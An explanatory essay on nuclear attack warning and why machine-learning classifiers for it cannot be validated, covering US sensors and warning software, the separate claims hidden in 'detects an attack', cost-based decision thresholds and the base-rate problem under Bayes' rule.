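# Why machine learning cannot be validated for detecting real nuclear attacks

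## How attack warning works and where machine learning enters

Attack warning is the judgement, based on sensor data, that missiles or aircraft are on their way to attack a country. The United States began building warning systems in the early 1950s, when it feared an attack by Soviet bombers, and has since added long-range radars and infrared satellites. Russia has a comparable network, but most other nuclear-armed states have much less. Warning matters most to a state that keeps the option of launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after sensors indicate an attack but before any warhead has exploded. If the warning were false, that state would start a nuclear war in the belief that it was already under attack.

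Some nuclear-armed states are considering machine learning, software that derives its rules from examples instead of taking them from a programmer, to help decide whether sensor data show an attack. Engineers usually test such software on real cases, but no one has ever attacked a country with nuclear missiles, so no real cases exist. This makes the software hard to validate, which means showing by evidence that it does its real task well enough in the conditions in which people will use it. How hard depends on what the sensors and the people who work with them do in the half hour that a missile takes to arrive.

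### One warning, minute by minute

An intercontinental ballistic missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Its engines burn for only the first three to five minutes. While they burn, the exhaust plume is bright in the infrared, and satellites some 36,000 kilometres up can detect it within about a minute of launch. The main American satellites that do this are the Space-Based Infrared System, or SBIRS. In *On the Precipice*, a study of US nuclear command and control for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) expects SBIRS to give the first indication of a ballistic missile attack.

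An older series of satellites, the Defense Support Program, worked alongside SBIRS until recently. Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the Space Force sent the last two to a graveyard orbit in September 2026, 56 years after the first launch. Their sensors had also picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions, because infrared sensors register heat from any source. A person or a machine therefore has to distinguish missiles from other sources of heat.

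Once the engines stop, the plume is gone, and radars track the warheads as they coast through space over the Arctic. Hays lists three stations, at Clear in Alaska, Pituffik in Greenland and Fylingdales in the United Kingdom, whose coverage overlaps along the shortest paths over the pole. Because the earth curves, a radar cannot detect the warheads until they climb above its horizon, roughly ten to fifteen minutes after launch. A radar measures distance directly by sending out a signal and timing the echo. From a series of echoes, a computer can work out how many objects there are, how fast they are moving and where they will fall. Other radars, in Massachusetts and California, cover the approaches from the sea, where a missile from a submarine might need half the time or less. Coverage to the south is thinner because the United States closed its south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, and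 Hays counts this as a gap.

Warning systems use both satellites and radars to meet a requirement called dual phenomenology, under which two sensors that work on different physical principles must both indicate an attack before anyone treats the warning as real.

Meanwhile, operators on the ground examine the tracks, each a series of detections that software has joined into the path of one object. Their reports go to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, where officers have a few minutes at most to state how confident they are that the attack is real. If they think it may be real, a conference call brings in senior commanders and then the president. Suppose radar confirmation comes at minute 12, the assessment and the call take three minutes, and missile crews need about five minutes to receive an order and fire. A president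 who wants the missiles out of their silos before minute 30 then has about ten minutes to decide. The process can begin before radar confirmation, and Hays suggests that SBIRS data alone might be enough to wake the president.

A separate set of sensors, the United States Nuclear Detonation Detection System, detects nuclear explosions. Its instruments, mainly on GPS satellites, pick up the flash, X-rays and radio pulse, which can show that a warhead has exploded and roughly where. This information comes too late for launch on warning, which means launching before the attacking warheads explode, but it would matter a great deal to a government that had decided to wait.

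### Rules written by hand and rules derived from examples

Before any officer speaks to a president, software selects which of many hot or moving points a person should examine. Warning systems have traditionally done this with rules that engineers write. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes early-warning software as a rule-based system that identifies a launch and a trajectory, then passes the result to human operators to check.

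The rules come from physics. A rocket under power accelerates, and its plume brightens and then cuts out. After burnout, gravity almost entirely determines the warhead's path, so engineers can predict where it will land from its position and speed at burnout, and can calculate the error in that prediction. A simplified rule might alert the operator if a source stays bright for longer than a set time, climbs and accelerates as a rocket does, and has a projected impact point in North America. Anyone with access to the code can read that rule and argue about it. If it raises a false alarm, an engineer can find the condition that failed to prevent it. But someone has to think of each condition beforehand, and there are more kinds of misleading heat sources than people tend to anticipate.

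Machine learning takes a different approach to the same sorting problem. The relevant kind is the supervised classifier, a program that trains on cases whose class people already know and then assigns each new case, here a missile track, to one of a few classes.

Engineers collect past tracks, label each one "missile" or "not a missile", and describe it by a list of numbers such as speed, altitude and change in brightness. Most of the tracks become training data. The classifier turns each list into a score between 0 and 1, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the classifier's internal settings so that missile tracks score nearer 1 and the others nearer 0. The engineers keep the remaining tracks out of training as held-out test data, because a flexible enough model can classify its training data perfectly by effectively memorising it. Only performance on unfamiliar tracks shows whether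 the model has learned a pattern that applies beyond the training data. Because the test tracks come from the same archive as the training tracks, the test measures performance only on the kinds of tracks in that archive.

Someone has to set a threshold so that tracks scoring above it go to the operator and tracks below it do not. Suppose a test set has 12,000 tracks that are not missiles and 10 that are. A threshold of 0.1 might pass 2,400 of the non-missile tracks and all 10 missiles. Raising it to 0.5 might pass 600 non-missile tracks and nine missiles, and raising it to 0.9 might pass 60 non-missile tracks and six missiles. Better data or a better model can reduce both kinds of error, but for any given model, moving the threshold reduces one kind and increases the other. In attack warning itself, the two errors are a false alarm, which is a warning when there is no attack, and a missed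 attack, which is no warning when an attack is under way.

Where the threshold should sit depends on what each error costs. If the score is an honest probability *p* that the track is a missile, it makes sense to pass the track on whenever *p* times the cost of a miss exceeds (1 − *p*) times the cost of a wrong alert. That puts the threshold at

cost of a wrong alert ÷ (cost of a wrong alert + cost of a miss).

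Setting the threshold is easy for a filter that only saves operators some work. If missing a missile is 999 times as bad as wasting a moment of an operator's attention, the probability threshold is 0.001, and nearly everything doubtful reaches the operators. For a verdict that the country is under nuclear attack, a missed attack and a false alarm may each kill millions of people, and no test data can determine how much worse one is than the other.

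Mishra and Reiner contrast machine learning with deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and note that nuclear planners have historically preferred software whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. An ordinary classifier is also deterministic once training stops, so the important difference is probably that it has no stated reason for its boundary between "missile" and "not a missile". A calculation based on physics still applies to a trajectory no engineer has seen before, because gravity acts on it like any other, but a learned boundary has no such support for inputs unlike its training examples. A program can also combine the two methods by computing speed and altitude from physics and leaving only the final sorting to a trained model.

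### What the United States has in service, in development and on order

The best-documented American project is a mixture of this kind. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, an official Space Force account, describes False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, software for SBIRS that compares dozens of features of each track and marks it as real or false. Space Force personnel follow more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, and for every real one there are about 1,200 false ones. That works out at five or six real events a month. (Sodders calls the others false alarms. They are false tracks, sensor readings that turn out not to be missiles, and hardly any of them would come near to being a false alarm of nuclear attack. The "real" events, for their part, are launches such as those in the wars in Ukraine and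 the Middle East.)

In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, the software removed 80% of the false ones without discarding a real one. At the monthly rate above, operators would still have about 1,300 false tracks a month to review, or about 240 for each real event. Sodders does not say how many of the tracks in the study were real, so it is unclear how strongly the result shows that the software keeps real ones. Northrop Grumman, the developer, claims a lower reduction of 70% on its *Ground Systems* page, where it describes the software as a concept that draws on SBIRS archives of past real and false tracks.

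It is also not quite clear what happens to a track that the software rejects. Sodders writes of reducing the false events that operators see, which could mean that the software withholds some tracks. John Stengel, a director at Northrop, told the defence news site C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the system would flag a doubtful track but still show it to the operator, who would decide. The operator could then always overrule the software, which would be impossible if it withheld the track.

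The Space Force expected to accept the software for operations by early 2025, and Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* also gave 2025 as the year of its first operational use. There appears to have been no public announcement that it entered service, so on the public record it is still in development.

On September 23, 2025, according to Space Operations Command, the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted new software for processing missile-warning data, part of a programme called FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution). Its maker, SciTec (2025), claims "AI/ML throughout the stack", meaning artificial intelligence and machine learning at every layer of the software, and credits the new processing with detecting fainter threats sooner. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying arm, praised the better sensor processing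 and longer tracking when it announced the same delivery, but did not mention machine learning. The evidence that machine learning is deployed in US missile warning therefore comes largely from a contractor's press release. It is also unclear from that release whether the machine learning only cleans up images or judges whether a track is a missile, which would be a much more important role. A later release, Firefly Aerospace's *Firefly's SciTec Achieves Operational Milestone for U.S. Space Force FORGE System*, repeats the claim and adds that FORGE now takes in data from another wide-view satellite.

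NORAD has its own tool, Pathfinder. Mishra and Reiner report that it combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture, a process called sensor fusion, and that it has helped operators assess threats faster. A budget summary on HigherGov, a site that tracks government contracts, lists development work on machine learning to fuse satellite data and reduce the mental load on missile-warning operators.

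The most ambitious plan is so far only a request for proposals. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, wants a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine" to combine video, radar, satellite imagery and classified reports. It should produce alerts with confidence scores within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The alerts may go to an analyst who approves each step, a supervisor who can step in, or an automated workflow. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) adds that the tools should also attribute threats and give high-confidence notices about closely spaced objects even when the data are degraded. Vendors had until September 24, 2026 to respond. The request covers space and missile threats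 in general, not nuclear attack specifically, but the sensors and the objects they track are largely the same.

Hays expects this kind of fusion to reduce false alarms. He also points out that SBIRS has a formal nuclear certification, which involves a rigorous process meant to ensure that a system performs exactly as intended. He says the military is fielding newer, more distributed sensor networks faster than anyone can work out how to certify them.

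General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, promised in 2025 to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the positive human actions needed to carry out such a decision. Cotton's word "informing" ought to cover warning assessment, which Section 1638 does not name. Neither his promise nor the act specifies whether the person in the loop must see the sensor data or may see only what a classifier has let through.

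## Deciding what exactly has to be validated

An evaluator who has to judge whether such software is fit for use first needs a written statement of what it must get right. "Detects a nuclear attack" looks like one claim, but it combines at least six:

1. A launch has occurred.
2. The object is a missile of a particular type.
3. It will land in a particular area.
4. It belongs to an attack and not to a test, a space launch or a conventional strike.
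5. It carries a nuclear warhead.
6. The attack is large enough to threaten the second-strike force, the nuclear weapons that a country expects to survive an attack and have available for retaliation.

Claims about detection, classification and attribution to a particular actor are easy to confuse. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* solicitation covers all three in a single tool with confidence-scored alerts. A score of 0.97 means little until the developer specifies which claim it applies to, because a system could assign 97% confidence to a launch and have almost no basis for calling it an attack.

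### Claims that real events can test

The US military itself separates some of these claims. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, Nautilus Institute director Hayes (2026; not the Hays quoted earlier) examines a missile-warning instruction that US Strategic Command issued in 2011 and that newer rules may have replaced. The instruction defines detection as picking out a launch or nuclear explosion from background noise such as the aurora and solar glare, and discrimination as working out whether the event threatens US interests. Its drafters accepted that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

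The easiest claim to test is that a launch has occurred. Infrared satellites observe the plume directly, and launches are common. A NORAD general told Canadian members of parliament that assessing missile launches detected around the world is daily work for NORAD (testimony on openparliament.ca). The evaluator can usually confirm afterwards from radar data or public announcements whether there was a launch, and can then count both kinds of error. In the instruction's terms, a "false report" includes a released report of an event that did not occur, and a "mission failure" is an event that an operator should have reported and did not. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, regards AI as less risky where people can check its output in this way against a clear ground truth, an independently known right answer.

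Software can identify a missile's type from the brightness of its plume, how long it burns and how the missile accelerates. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Test flights and wars supply labelled examples of missiles that have flown, so the evaluator can measure errors for each of those types, but not for a missile that has yet to fly. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) warns that a model trained too closely on Russian and Chinese missiles may misclassify a new North Korean one. The evaluator can therefore vouch for the software only on a list of types, and the written claim should include that list.

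Predicting where a missile will land may require a second kind of sensor. *Stabilizing Decisions* (2015), by the retired Russian general Dvorkin, explains that Russia's satellites could show where missiles came from and roughly how large an attack was, but radars were needed to determine where the missiles were headed. There are plenty of real examples for testing these predictions, because every test missile comes down somewhere and the evaluator can compare that point with the predicted one. It hardly matters that these missiles were not part of an attack, because a warhead coasting under gravity moves in much the same way in either case.

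It matters more for boost-glide weapons, which ride up on a rocket and then glide and manoeuvre towards the target. According to a discussion of American plans for such weapons published by the Carnegie Endowment (2013), satellites might detect the booster, but Russian radars would pick up the glider only just before it struck. The warning would be nearly useless by the time anyone knew the landing area.

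NORAD officers have long made this kind of judgement routinely. *Defensive Watch*, a 1985 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, described how the command director contacted sensor sites worldwide after a foreign launch and quickly reported whether the missile threatened North America.

Under the 2011 instruction, a missile threat is any missile event that could threaten North America, areas within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, or US forces, allies or national security interests. The definition depends on where the missile may come down, so a test missile that strays towards Alaska meets it, regardless of its payload or its owner's intent. A system could therefore identify every "missile threat" correctly in trials without anyone learning whether it can recognise an attack.

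### Claims that depend on intention, payload and scale

A plume or a radar track doesn't show why someone fired a missile. In its first minutes, a submarine-launched missile on a test flight looks much like one fired in war, and a space rocket can resemble a long-range missile. Operators distinguish them partly by using information that doesn't come from the sensors. The instruction has a separate category for pre-planned US and Canadian launches, which operators can recognise because they know the schedule. The NORAD general said that for foreign launches, his colleagues try to understand the geopolitical situation around the event. Agahi doubts that AI systems will have enough of that political and military context.

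Lin considers judgements of intent inherently risky for AI. He gives the example of November 1979, when a training tape ended up in a working American warning computer. A realistic training tape contains all the sensor data that operators would expect in a real attack, and someone had to look beyond that data to find the mistake. Lin therefore thinks an AI that combined the sensor data would almost certainly have declared the attack real.

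There have been many tests, space launches and conventional strikes, so an evaluator can measure how often the software mistakes one of them for a nuclear attack. Because there has been no nuclear missile attack, nobody can measure how often the software would recognise one, and a program that always answered "no nuclear attack" would have made no errors so far.

Identifying the warhead is harder still, because infrared satellites and radars observe only the outside of a missile and its motion. According to Defense News' *Russia warns it will see any incoming missile as nuclear* (2020), two officers of the Russian General Staff wrote that there would be no way to determine whether an incoming ballistic missile had a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Russia's policy would therefore be to treat any attacking missile as nuclear. If Russia followed this policy, it would never mistake a nuclear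 missile for a conventional one, but it would mistake every attacking conventional missile for a nuclear one.

*Is It a Nuke?* (Acton 2020) shows that analysts struggle to tell nuclear weapons from conventional ones even before a launch, when they have far more time. In 1962 the Soviet Union shipped about eighty coastal-defence cruise missiles to Cuba with their nuclear warheads. US intelligence spotted the missiles but wrongly concluded that they were conventional. Acton finds only one probable case of such a mistake during an attack, at Hiroshima in 1945, when the Japanese presumably took a nuclear-armed aircraft for a conventionally armed one. There is therefore no archive of nuclear missile attacks from which software could learn the difference, even if sensors could record it.

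Sensors can partly determine the size of an attack. Satellites can count plumes and radars can count objects, although the Defense Innovation Unit acknowledges that existing tools struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects. Hayes notes that hundreds of missiles may fly in a day in recent wars, which provides some real data for software that counts them.

Whether a given number of warheads threatens the second-strike force depends on things that no warning sensor observes, such as how accurate the warheads are, how well the silos would withstand them and how many submarines are at sea. Someone has to estimate these with a model of the country's own forces. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles would probably survive a first strike. Dvorkin thinks that no sensible leader would launch immediately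 on a report of one or several missiles. A system could correctly detect incoming nuclear missiles and still misjudge whether the country has to respond quickly.

The full statement is true only if every part is true, so the probabilities of the parts multiply. Suppose the software assigns a 99% probability to the launch, 99% to the missile type given the launch, and 99% to the landing area given both. The probability that all three are right is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%. If there is then an even chance that such a missile belongs to a nuclear attack, the combined probability is about 49%, and perfect sensors would raise it only to 50%.

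Under the solicitation, having validated a model on "representative operational test cases" is an advantage for a vendor but not a requirement. A vendor can assemble such cases for launches, missile types and landing areas, but would have to invent them for nuclear attacks.

### How probable an attack must be before anyone acts

The evaluator also needs to know how much error is tolerable, which depends on what someone will do with the answer. Falcone and colleagues describe four possible outcomes of an attack warning, since the warning may be real or false and the president may launch or not. The two to avoid are launching irretrievably on a false warning and failing to launch on a real one.

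The rule is the one that sets the threshold for a filter on false tracks, but a wrong alert now means a nuclear launch instead of a wasted moment. Let C_F be the cost of acting on a false alarm, and C_M the extra loss from not acting in a real attack. Acting costs less on average when the probability of attack exceeds

C_F / (C_F + C_M).

Strategists were comparing consequences in this way long before machine learning. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960), a RAND Corporation paper, presents a model in which each superpower can strike or wait. At some probability of an enemy strike, the two choices look equally good.

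C_M covers only the *extra* loss from not launching immediately, chiefly losing the use of weapons that the attack would destroy. It excludes the many deaths that a real attack would cause whether or not the government fired back. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), a standard work on errors with unequal costs, shows how to avoid economically incoherent cost tables. Counting all the destruction from a nuclear attack as a cost of not launching would produce such a table.

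Three illustrative cases show how far the threshold can move:

| Relative costs | Calculation | Probability of attack needed to act |
|---|---|---|
| C_M equals C_F | 1 / (1 + 1) | more than 50% |
| C_M is nine times C_F | 1 / (1 + 9) | more than 10% |
| C_F is ninety-nine times C_M | 99 / (99 + 1) | more than 99% |

Suppose a warning has a 30% chance of being real. A government would launch if it considered a missed attack nine times as bad as a false alarm, even though there is probably no attack, but it would hold back if it considered the two errors equally bad.

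The threshold gives the evaluator a target. If a government acts only on warnings that are more than 99% likely to be real, then fewer than one in 100 of the warnings it acts on will be false, on average. With a threshold of 10%, up to nine in ten could be false. This share differs from the error rate on a test set because it also depends on how rare attacks are. Even 99% is an alarming standard for launching nuclear weapons, because it allows a nearly one in 100 chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. To bring that chance down to one in 10,000, a government would have to treat a mistaken launch as 9,999 times as bad as the extra loss from waiting.

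That ratio is easier to defend for a country whose weapons would mostly survive. Dvorkin argues that the United States and Russia could both give up launch on warning without weakening deterrence, because each has forces that guarantee a second strike. For them, C_M is fairly small.

A government that fears losing its whole arsenal may be unable to retaliate if it waits, and an enemy who expects this may be more willing to attack. A larger C_M lowers the threshold, so the government accepts weaker evidence, even if its sensors are worse. But C_F is also enormous, because a mistaken launch against a stronger nuclear power could bring about the destruction the government fears. The threshold therefore falls only if the government considers losing its arsenal even worse.

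"Acting" on a warning can also mean taking a step short of launching. In 2020, Acton judged that only the United States and Russia could start a nuclear response before incoming weapons explode. Elsewhere, a warning might lead a government to disperse its mobile missiles, which would usually do much less harm than a launch if the alarm were false.

The US military already accepts different error rates for different purposes. Hayes explains that because missiles fired within a region arrive so quickly, commanders there prefer a fast report to an unambiguous one and accept more false reports as a result. Such a false report may only send troops to their shelters, but for warning of an attack on North America, the 2011 instruction allows "little room for error".

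The rule leaves out the option to wait for more information. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Pate-Cornell, 2015) studies a related choice, whether an intelligence analyst should alert a leader now or wait until more is known. Waiting makes sense if new data could change the decision and will arrive in time to act on. Suppose that at minute 2 satellite data indicate an attack, and radar data should arrive by minute 15. A government with a threshold of 50% would be foolish to launch at minute 3 on a probability of 60%, because it could look at the radar data first and still have time to launch.

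It also leaves out partial and reversible responses. Falcone and colleagues favour retired admiral James Winnefeld's proposal to "decide under attack". The president could order a delayed strike that would go ahead even if the president died or lost communications, but could cancel it if the warning proved false. The order might also ready only some forces, such as submarines and land-based missiles, while bombers stay on the ground. This reduces the harm from both errors, although Falcone and colleagues concede that an enemy might fake an attack convincingly on several systems and then cut communications before the president could cancel. Each possible step has different consequences and therefore needs its own threshold, so a 1% chance of attack may justify waking the president but not launching.

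The rule also sets no moral limits. With a threshold of 10%, following it can mean killing millions of people in a country that is almost 90% likely to have done nothing. Many people would refuse to do that whatever the consequences of not launching. Hayes holds that the laws of armed conflict oblige states to do everything possible to avoid a nuclear war. If a government took this to rule out launching on sensor data alone, it would not need a launch threshold, and its evaluator would only have to check whether the software was good enough for lesser steps, such as waking people up.

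## Calculating how often an alarm would be true

To use such a threshold, a government has to know how probable an attack is when the alarm sounds. Trials of the software can't provide that probability by themselves. At best they provide the detection rate, which is the probability of an alarm if there is an attack, and the false-alarm rate, which is the probability of an alarm if there is none. A system that detects 99% of attacks can still be wrong almost every time it sounds the alarm.

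### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule, a formula from elementary probability theory, combines these error rates with a prior to give the probability of an attack. The prior is the probability that someone assigns to an attack before looking at the sensor data.

Let A stand for an attack on a given day, W for a warning on that day, and P(W | A) for the probability of a warning given an attack. The probability that both happen is P(A) × P(W | A), the chance of an attack times the chance that the system detects it. It is also P(W) × P(A | W), the chance of a warning times the chance that a warning is true. These two products are equal, so dividing both by P(W) gives Bayes' rule:

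P(A | W) = P(A) × P(W | A) ÷ P(W)

A warning comes either with an attack or without one, so

P(W) = P(A) × P(W | A) + P(not A) × P(W | not A).

The probability that a given warning is true is the probability of getting a true warning divided by the probability of getting any warning, true or false.

Here is an example with purely illustrative numbers. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000 per day, or about 0.4% a year. The system detects 99% of attacks and raises one false alarm per 1,000 days. Over a million days, which is about 2,700 years, there would be ten attacks on average, and the system would detect 9.9 of them. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only 9.9 of roughly 1,010 alarms would be true, or about 1%. The formula gives the same answer:

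0.00001 × 0.99 ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098

Improving detection hardly helps. A system that never missed an attack would raise the share of true alarms only from 0.98% to 0.99%. To make 90% of alarms true, engineers would have to cut false alarms to about 1.1 per million days, or about one every 2,500 years. Reaching 99% would require a system that raised one false alarm about every 27,000 years, and proving such a rate would take an enormous number of trials.

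If the system reports nothing, the chance that an attack is under way falls to about 1 in 10 million, provided the detection rate really is 99%. The system could therefore be very good at reassuring a government even if its alarms were nearly useless as a reason to launch.

Now suppose there is a grave crisis and the chance of an attack rises to 1% per day. The sensors and the software are the same as before, but the alarm is now about 91% likely to be true:

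0.01 × 0.99 ÷ (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91

Two officers could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether an alarm is almost certainly false or almost certainly true. Writing the probabilities as odds makes the reason easier to see. An alarm from this system multiplies the odds of an attack by 990, which is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. If the odds before the alarm were 1 to 99,999, they become about 1 to 101, and if they were 1 to 99, they become 10 to 1. Test and evaluation can at most establish the multiplier, and the starting odds must come from another source because no sensor data contain them.

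### The same problem in computer security

People tend to overlook the prior when they judge what a positive result means, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through its consequences for software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. Its example is a small network that produces a million log entries a day and suffers one or two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten entries. At most 2 entries in 100,000 then belong to an intrusion.

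For two-thirds of its alarms to be true, software that detects every intrusion can wrongly flag only about 1 harmless entry in 100,000. If it detects 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, the share of true alarms falls only to 58%. But if it detects every intrusion and flags 1 harmless entry in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are true. Axelsson concluded that failure to suppress false alarms limits the usefulness of such software more than failure to recognise intrusions does.

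Axelsson then compared this requirement with published test results. A few detectors came close, but several had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. In one large trial for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, detection rates fell sharply for new kinds of attack. False alarms did not rise to match, but he suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks and not the ordinary traffic. A detector with too narrow a model of normal traffic would have performed better in that trial than on a real network.

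Axelsson admitted that his base rates were subjective and proposed that later researchers measure them. His calculation also applies to attack warning, but this proposal does not. Researchers could measure the base rate on a network with one or two attempted intrusions a day, since a year's records would contain hundreds of cases. A missile-warning centre could keep records for decades without observing a real nuclear attack.

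Axelsson also pointed out that a false-alarm rate depends on the unit it refers to, and a vendor's figures could easily mislead a buyer about this. One false alarm per 1,000 days is one every 2.7 years, while one per 1,000 tracks would mean six or seven every month at the Space Force's 6,500 or more potential missile events a month.

Erbacher (2022) returned to Axelsson's argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and called for researchers to analyse false positives as closely as true ones. This is necessary in attack warning because every alarm of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false.

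### A base rate that nobody can count

Forecasters can estimate the chance of rain in October by counting rainy days in past Octobers. The same method gives zero for nuclear missile attacks, because none has occurred in the roughly 70 years since the first intercontinental missiles. If an evaluator used zero as the prior probability of an attack, Bayes' rule would put the probability at zero after every alarm, however strong the evidence, and a warning system would be useless.

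Statisticians can estimate the annual probability of an attack from a period with no attacks, but the result depends heavily on the starting assumption. One common method first treats every annual probability between 0 and 100% as equally likely, then updates on each year without an attack. After *n* such years, the average estimate is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), so 70 years give about 1.4% a year. Another standard starting assumption, which puts more weight on values near 0 and 100%, gives about 0.7% from the same 70 years.

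In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler also had almost no cases from which to estimate a related unknown, the chance that leaders would launch if a serious false alarm reached them. For calm periods, they found one case that seemed applicable, a Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995 without leading to a launch. They combined this case with a starting assumption that every probability of a launch was equally likely, which gives an average chance of one in three (*Appendix and Supplement*, 2013). For crises, they found no applicable case and left every value from 0 to 100% equally likely, which openly represents their lack of knowledge.

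Seventy years without an attack are also weaker evidence of a low risk than they seem. The risk has presumably varied, but even if it had been a constant 1% a year, there would have been a 49% chance of no attack in that time. At 0.01% a year, the chance would have been 99%. The record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower risk, although the higher risk is a hundred times as large.

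Experts have therefore tried to estimate the probability of nuclear war by reasoning about how one might start. Martin Hellman, a professor at Stanford, puts the probability of a full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year, with a range of roughly 0.3% to 3%. In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) estimated the probability of nuclear war over the preceding 66 years at more than 50%, or at least 1% a year. With Hellman's range, an alarm in the example above would have a 0.8% to 7.6% chance of being true. Elsewhere Hellman writes that the range of possible failure rates for deterrence is so wide that even an estimate to the nearest power of ten might help the debate.

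The prior has to be the probability that someone is attacking this country with nuclear missiles today. Hellman's and Lundgren's estimates concern nuclear war in general, so their rough agreement does not measure the prior. Lundgren's figure also includes wars that begin when a government retaliates against an imaginary attack, so a government that used it as its prior would be counting the danger of its own false alarms as a reason to believe them.

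*Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* instead fits probability curves to deaths in past wars. One popular curve for such data, the power law, is unusable as a prior unless someone sets an upper limit on it, and the better-fitting curve depends on a state's strategy for escalation. The choice of curve largely determines the answer in any extrapolation from conventional wars to nuclear ones. This is hard to avoid because there are hardly any data on wars with the highest death tolls.

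In Bayesian statistics, a probability can be a degree of belief, so the calculation can still be meaningful without a count. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* defines probability this way for nuclear warning, but cautions that the figures may be "fuzzy" with so little evidence. It then raises the question of how leaders should treat uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

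Without choosing a prior, an evaluator can report how likely an attack must already have been for an alarm to reach a given level of reliability. With a multiplier of 990, an alarm is more likely true than false only if the chance of an attack that day was already above about 0.1%. For the alarm to be 99% likely to be true, the chance must have been about 9%. Leaders can then argue about whether the day's danger was that high.

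Machine learning makes this harder because the prior can be hidden in the training data. Suppose developers train a classifier on equal numbers of invented attacks and harmless events. If the classifier is well calibrated on that mixture, its scores will be right if half of all real events are attacks. A score of 0.99 then means odds of 99 to 1 that an event is an attack. But if only 1 in 100,000 real events is an attack, the correct odds are about 1 to 1,000, and the display should show about 0.1% instead of 99%. Engineers can correct for this easily, but only if they know the true base rate. Otherwise, the scores will still reflect a proportion of attacks that the developers chose for convenience.

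### Whether a crisis supplies the missing prior

Hardly any leader would launch on an alarm outside a crisis, so this calculation may seem irrelevant. Alarms matter in a crisis, when the prior probability of an attack is high, and in that case the example gave a 91% chance that an alarm was true. RAND notes that nuclear use, accidental or otherwise, is generally assumed to be more likely during a conventional conflict. Barrett and colleagues included a variant of their model in which leaders believe an alarm only during a crisis.

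The United States seems to have built this idea into its procedures. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence (what the government knew of the other side's intentions and preparations). Any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence assessment. Barrett and colleagues, who quote this passage, compare strategic intelligence to a Bayesian prior. If intelligence already pointed to an attack, a warning from a single sensor could be enough for high confidence. Blair warned that tension plus one false alarm might convince NORAD that a Soviet attack had begun.

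Requiring less sensor evidence when an attack is more likely is sound reasoning, but only if the prior is about right. A chance of 1% per day is very high. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, US forces were on raised alert for 30 days, and at 1% per day the chance of an attack in that time would have been 26%. If the true figure in a crisis is 0.1% per day, the alarm in the example is only 50% likely to be true. There have been far too few such crises for anyone to tell from experience which figure is closer to the truth.

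An officer may also count the crisis twice. If a tool combines sensor data with classified reports, it may already have raised its score because tension is high. An officer who raises it again for the same reason can greatly overestimate the chance of an attack. In the example, the crisis multiplies the odds of an attack by about 1,000. Applying that factor twice would give odds of about ten to one in favour of an attack before any sensor had detected anything.

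In September 1983, at a time of high tension between the superpowers, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) recounts that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles and knew that the system was new and relatively untested. He correctly judged the alarm false. The higher probability of an attack during a crisis, considered alone, would have pushed him towards the wrong answer. He corrected for it by guessing how a real attack would look and how often the new system might fail.

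Even a correct prior would not be enough, because the 91% also depends on the system raising false alarms no more often in a crisis than in peacetime. That is doubtful, partly because the warning staff's own rules change in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues report that from 1977 to 1983 the United States held between 43 and 255 Missile Display Conferences a year, the calls that follow a first indication from one type of sensor. It held at most two Threat Assessment Conferences a year, the more serious next step, which usually required confirmation from another type of sensor. In a crisis, according to Blair, one type would suffice, and NORAD would treat an unexplained sensor outage as a positive sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it. Events that are a nuisance on an ordinary day could then count towards a warning of nuclear war. Barrett and colleagues cite comparable arrangements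 in Russia, where radar data alone could produce a "missile attack" signal.

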